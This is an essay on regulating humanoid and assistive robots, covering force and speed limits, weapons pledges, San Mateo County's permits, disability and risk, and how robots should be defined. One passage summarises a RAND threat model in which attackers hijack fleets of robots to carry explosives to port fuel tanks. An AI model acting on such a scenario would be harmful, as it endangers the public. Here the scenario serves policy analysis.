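The European Parliament went further in a resolution of 16 February 2017, passed by 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions. It asked the European Commission to propose laws on robotics and attached model licences for designers and users. Under these licences, designers would include kill switches and make robots identifiable as robots, and users could not modify a robot to work as a weapon. The Parliament also warned that children, old people and disabled people might become emotionally attached to robots.

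The resolution had no legal force, and the Commission never introduced the licences. Much of the public argument was about a different suggestion, that the most advanced robots might one day have legal status as "electronic persons". Some of the practical ideas survived, such as the duty in the AI Act to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

These proposals would protect people from being misled or handled without consent, without making robots weaker or slower. A force limit cannot provide that protection.

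### A robot that people could outrun and overpower

When Elon Musk announced Tesla's humanoid in August 2021, he promised that people would be able to run away from it and most likely overpower it. Tesla's presentation gave a top speed of 5 mph (2.2 m/s), a mass of 57 kg, and the ability to lift 68 kg from the floor. The limit was attractive because it was easy to understand and would work even if the software failed. But Tesla only promised it, and no regulator has adopted it.

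The speed limit would protect some people much better than others. A healthy adult can easily run faster than 2.2 m/s. Someone using a walking frame at 0.5 m/s with a five-metre lead would have about three seconds before a robot moving at the limit caught up. Other makers have not accepted the limit. 1X gives NEO a running speed of 6.2 m/s, which few people could match for long.

"Overpower" could mean pushing the robot over or getting free of its grip. Pushing it over is fairly easy in principle. If the 57 kg robot's weight is centred 10 cm in front of its heels, a steady backward push at a height of 1.4 m will tip it once the force reaches

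57 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.10 m / 1.4 m ≈ 40 N

That is about the weight of a 4 kg object. A working robot would step back to recover, though, and if it did fall, it might land on someone.

Getting free of a robot's hold is harder, because a robot strong enough to lift a person is too strong for that person to overpower. To lift 68 kg, the robot has to exert about 670 N, or 335 N with each arm. Many adults could not break a hold that strong, and few frail people could.

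A maker could keep a narrower promise, that anyone can open the robot's hand. Each of NEO's fingertips pulls with up to 45 N, so most adults could probably prise the fingers open one at a time. A robot could then keep a weak grip and lift people with its forearms or a sling. This would be worth testing with the old people the robot is meant for.

### Keeping weapons off general-purpose robots

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, Unitree and three other robotics companies published an open letter pledging not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses where possible and to look for technical features that would make arming a robot harder. The companies did not object to technology that governments already use for defence and law enforcement.

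A pledge restrains only the companies that keep it. Ghost Robotics, an American maker of four-legged robots, did not sign, and one of its machines had carried a rifle at a military trade show the year before. Manufacturers also lose control of their robots once they sell them. In 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back at a military exercise, and news reports identified it as a Unitree model. Unitree said it did not sell to the military.

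A 2023 Massachusetts bill, supported by Boston Dynamics, would have banned the sale and use of robots with mounted weapons and fined offenders, with exemptions for the armed forces. It does not appear to have become law. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted in November 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed its decision a week later after protests.

Most of these rules suit a robot dog, which needs a mount to carry a gun, but a humanoid with good hands can pick up a weapon made for people. Load sensors would not help much, because a bag of shopping can weigh as much as a 3 kg rifle. That leaves only refusal by the AI model, with all the weaknesses of such refusals. A ban still lets police act against whoever arms a robot and gives reputable makers a clear rule for turning customers away. It also does not limit the care assistive robots can give, because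 no care task requires a gun.

### San Mateo County's permits

Ray Mueller, an elected supervisor in San Mateo County, California, proposed in August 2026 to require permits for businesses that use humanoids. Cartwright reports in *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots* that each robot would need an emergency kill switch, would have to meet disability-access and sanitation standards, and could not have an active recall or a pattern of catastrophic failure. A trained person would have to supervise it on site at all times. Permit fees could pay for equipment to fight lithium-ion battery fires.

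The supervision rule would have severely limited autonomy. A business saves little labour if a person has to stand beside the robot. The rule would also have excluded services like Tau Robotics, which cleans homes in neighbouring San Francisco for $30 an hour with robots that operators supervise remotely.

The county's board unanimously adopted Mueller's resolution on 11 August. The resolution only directed county staff to draft an ordinance, according to KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots*, although ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026) presents the permits and kill switches as new requirements. Mueller told KQED that the aim was not to prohibit the technology or even to put guardrails on it.

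On 15 September the board voted 4–0 to advance the ordinance, which now gave much more attention to jobs. Final adoption was still pending. TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026) reports that businesses would have to disclose safety information and assess the economic impact. They would also have to offer displaced workers another job at equal pay, give them 60 days' notice and severance, or pay into a retraining fund. The ordinance would apply only in unincorporated areas, outside the county's cities (The Almanac, *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots*, 2026).

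Very little of this limits what a robot can do. The main safety benefit may be the records. Nobody publishes how many injuries humanoids cause per hour of use, and a county that issues permits could require that figure for renewal. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group Pause AI, welcomed the resolution but told ABC7 that it is hard to anticipate what could go wrong. The records would also help people anticipate problems, but only after the first accidents had happened.

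### Restricting combinations of capability

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, focuses on the risk of an attacker taking over many robots at once more than on the risk of one robot hurting one person. Its worst case involves robots that move easily, have hands that can manipulate almost anything, and carry a computer powerful enough to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Such robots would be "one software update or hack away" from an organised attack.

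Because the same combination makes a robot valuable, Vermeer and colleagues find few if any "no regrets" rules, rules that would reduce the risk everywhere without an economic cost. They recommend restrictions that depend on the setting. A robot vacuum cleaner would need hardly any rules in a home and more on a military base, and it would be banned from a command centre. They would ban armed, generally capable robots in all civilian settings.

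These proposals build on least functionality, a principle from computer security. Under this principle, a robot should have only the sensors, joints, strength and computing power its job requires, and its maker should have to justify anything extra. The argument for weak motors in home robots rests on the same idea.

Vermeer and colleagues also give examples of possible rules, several of which would directly affect assistive robots. The table lists six of these rules with their likely effects in care.

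| Possible rule | Likely effect on an assistive robot | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI in the robot's controller, only narrower AI | Keeps trained chores but may fail at unexpected requests | Nobody has an agreed test for AGI |
| Wireless signals only from authorised controllers | Remote help can continue over an encrypted link | A stolen account still works |
| Software updates only at a wired charging station | No change of behaviour halfway through a lift | A faulty update can still reach every robot |
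| Limits on grip strength and range of motion in elder care | Less pinching during lifts | Too low a limit prevents the lift |
| Receivers for "keep away" signals | A care home could keep robots out of its medicine store | A false signal could keep a robot from its owner |
| Remote shutdown | Someone can stop a hijacked robot | The robot may be holding a person |

Some of these rules conflict. Blocking most wireless signals gives attackers fewer ways into a robot, but keep-away receivers and remote shutdown add new ones. The rule on AGI has also become more disruptive since 2025, because general-purpose AI models can now control robot arms without special training. Vermeer and colleagues would still let such a model help create a narrower controller, which a maker could test before installing it. That compromise seems sensible for a robot with a short list of jobs, but restrictive for one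 meant to attempt any task.

Perlo, Robey and colleagues also cover robots directly in *Embodied AI* (2025), along with other AI systems that act in the physical world. They review policy in the United States, the European Union and Britain and conclude that rules for industrial robots and self-driving cars leave large gaps. They recommend mandatory testing and certification, clearer rules on who pays for harm, and plans for the economic effects. Certification could turn a maker's chosen limits into a condition of sale. It would help most if it covered the model that decides what the robot does, which European machinery law usually leaves the maker to assess.

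Clearer liability would probably have less effect on its own. If a fleet of 10,000 home robots caused one serious injury a year and the maker paid $2 million for it, the cost would be $200 per robot a year, or 1% of NEO's price. A maker might prefer that cost to a limit that makes the robot less attractive to buyers.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes a more general argument in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the greatest danger comes from AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that systems with only one or two of these are much easier to control. He proposes caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, and strict liability for developers of systems that combine all three.

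Aguirre is writing about AI in general, and his caps would hardly affect a robot's own hardware. He proposes limiting a running system to 10²⁰ operations per second, tens of thousands of times what a humanoid's onboard computer can perform. His argument is still useful to a robot maker, because a home humanoid is meant to be both general and autonomous, and its model is becoming more intelligent. If the maker has to limit generality, autonomy or intelligence, limiting autonomy would probably burden the user least, since approving a few dangerous steps is much less restrictive than having a robot with a fixed list of skills.

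Agility Robotics has mostly asked governments for support. In March 2025 it joined Tesla, Boston Dynamics and others in urging the US Congress to adopt a national robotics strategy, with a federal office, tax incentives, and money for research and training. Agility also calls for makers to measure how often their person detectors fail, which is good advice regardless of the company's commercial interests. It has spent years on safety-rated controllers and sells to warehouses, so strict evidence requirements would cost it less than they would cost a rival that is sending robots straight into homes. It has less reason to support a cap on payload or speed, which would limit its product.

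### Many weak robots

A force limit protects the person next to the robot, but an attacker who controls thousands of robots doesn't need any of them to be strong. Opening a gas tap takes a few newtons, so a robot that stays within every contact limit could open one, lock the front door and stand in the hallway. Limiting each machine's force would also hardly change the attack that Vermeer and colleagues imagine, in which robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, where about a million people live or work.

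But humanoids play a small part in this scenario. Vermeer and colleagues reach their large totals by counting driverless cars, drones and warehouse carts as robots. Few humanoids are at work yet, and a lorry can carry far more explosives than a robot with a 25 kg payload. The danger from humanoids will grow with their numbers, so there is some time to prepare.

Physical limits are still partly useful in a mass attack, because slow robots give people more time to leave and police more time to respond. But a soft, light body is not enough protection, and the main defences have to be in security and in how makers run their fleets. For example, if each group of robots used different keys, one stolen key would not give access to all of them.

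### Disabled people and the right to take risks

Henry Evans, a Californian who became quadriplegic after a stroke, worked with researchers to control a PR2, a large two-armed research robot. He used it to shave his face and to scratch an itch without asking anyone for help. A rule that kept robots away from people's heads would have prevented both.

Such rules can take away what disability advocates call the "dignity of risk". Robert Perske used the phrase in 1972 to argue that people who are protected from every danger also lose much of ordinary life. Any adult who can lift a kettle may buy and use one without a permit, but a disabled adult who relies on a robot to lift it cannot use it if the robot refuses. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities also commits governments to promoting assistive technology, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that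 care robots must do less than other robots.

Supporters of strict limits can reply that other people are often at risk too. A robot strong enough to lift its owner can also hurt a visiting grandchild, who has not agreed to the risk. Some users cannot judge the risk, and others have no real choice because the robot is the only help available. Supporters can also argue that a defective product is unacceptable even if the buyer wants it.

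That reply supports limits that protect bystanders and people who cannot consent. It is a much weaker argument for restricting a competent adult who wants a robot to bring a razor to his own face. Powered wheelchairs are a workable precedent, because a clinician or dealer can set a chair's top speed and acceleration to suit its user. A home robot could arrive with cautious limits, and a trained assessor could raise some of them after seeing the person use it. The speed limit near other people would not change. Assessments would cost money and cause some delay, so they should be required only for the riskier settings, and disabled people should help decide which ones those are.

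### Several simple machines

Using simpler machines for the same work may be better than putting so much effort into restricting a general-purpose robot. A ceiling hoist can lift a heavy adult, but it moves slowly and cannot leave its rail. A feeding arm bolted to a table can be weak because a forkful of food weighs very little. A locked dispenser can handle pills without recognising them. An engineer can list nearly everything each of these machines will do, which is impossible for a humanoid.

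Vermeer and colleagues propose steering makers towards specialised designs because a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. Specialised robots also perform better at present. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, told KQED that humanoids are good at walking and backflips but very poor at motor skills, and he expects practical ones to take at least another ten years. Progress in the past year suggests they could arrive sooner, but for now a hoist is still a better choice for someone who needs help getting out of bed.

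However, much of the help people need consists of small, odd jobs, such as retrieving a phone from behind the bed, replacing a blanket that has slid off, or closing a curtain when the sun is in someone's eyes. No company will sell a separate machine for each of these. A home full of specialised devices also has many chargers and controls, and a carer usually has to move the person from one device to the next.

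A restricted general robot could do these jobs without being a humanoid. Hello Robot's Stretch has a single telescoping arm on a tall pole with a small wheeled base. It weighs about 25 kg, lifts about 2 kg and can reach the floor. It could pick up the phone and pull up the blanket, but it is far too weak to lift a person or throw anything heavy. A robot like this and a hoist for lifting might together meet most of a bedridden person's needs, and the robot would be much weaker than a humanoid. It would not climb stairs or carry the laundry basket, and a family that wants those things will still be tempted by a humanoid.

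### Which robots a rule should cover

A law aimed at humanoids would not cover Stretch or Henry Evans's PR2, which rolls on wheels. In a draft guideline in August 2026, China's industry ministry proposed defining humanoids as AI-driven devices with "human-like forms and capabilities" that can perform complex tasks autonomously, according to China.org.cn's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). A maker could put two strong arms on a wheeled cart, leave off the head, and argue that the form is not human-like, even though the arms would hit just as hard.

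Between August and September, San Mateo County moved from Mueller's proposal, which was about humanoids, to an ordinance that covers any robot that runs on rechargeable lithium-ion batteries, uses cameras or sensors, operates with some autonomy, and works where employees or the public can go. The ordinance covers the wheeled cart and apparently a supermarket's floor-cleaning robot, but it would not cover a powerful robot that runs from a wall socket. The battery criterion makes sense for a rule about fires but is a poor guide to whether a robot can break someone's arm.

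A human shape matters for some purposes. People may trust a robot with a face more than they should, and a falling biped is a different hazard from a cart that stays upright. But shape is an imperfect test even for emotional attachment. Paro, a robot that looks like a baby seal, has comforted people with dementia for years, and a mandatory standard for humanoids would not cover it.

Rules meant to prevent injury would work better if they were based on the property that causes it. A regulator could set duties for any mobile robot above a certain mass, or for any arm that can exert more than a stated force with its software limits removed. The maker could measure both with a scale and a force gauge. Companies would then design robots to fall just under the threshold, as they do with most thresholds, but here the result would be lighter robots with weaker arms. Generality is harder to measure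 than mass or force, so a rule about tasks might apply to any robot whose maker advertises it for jobs the maker has not listed.
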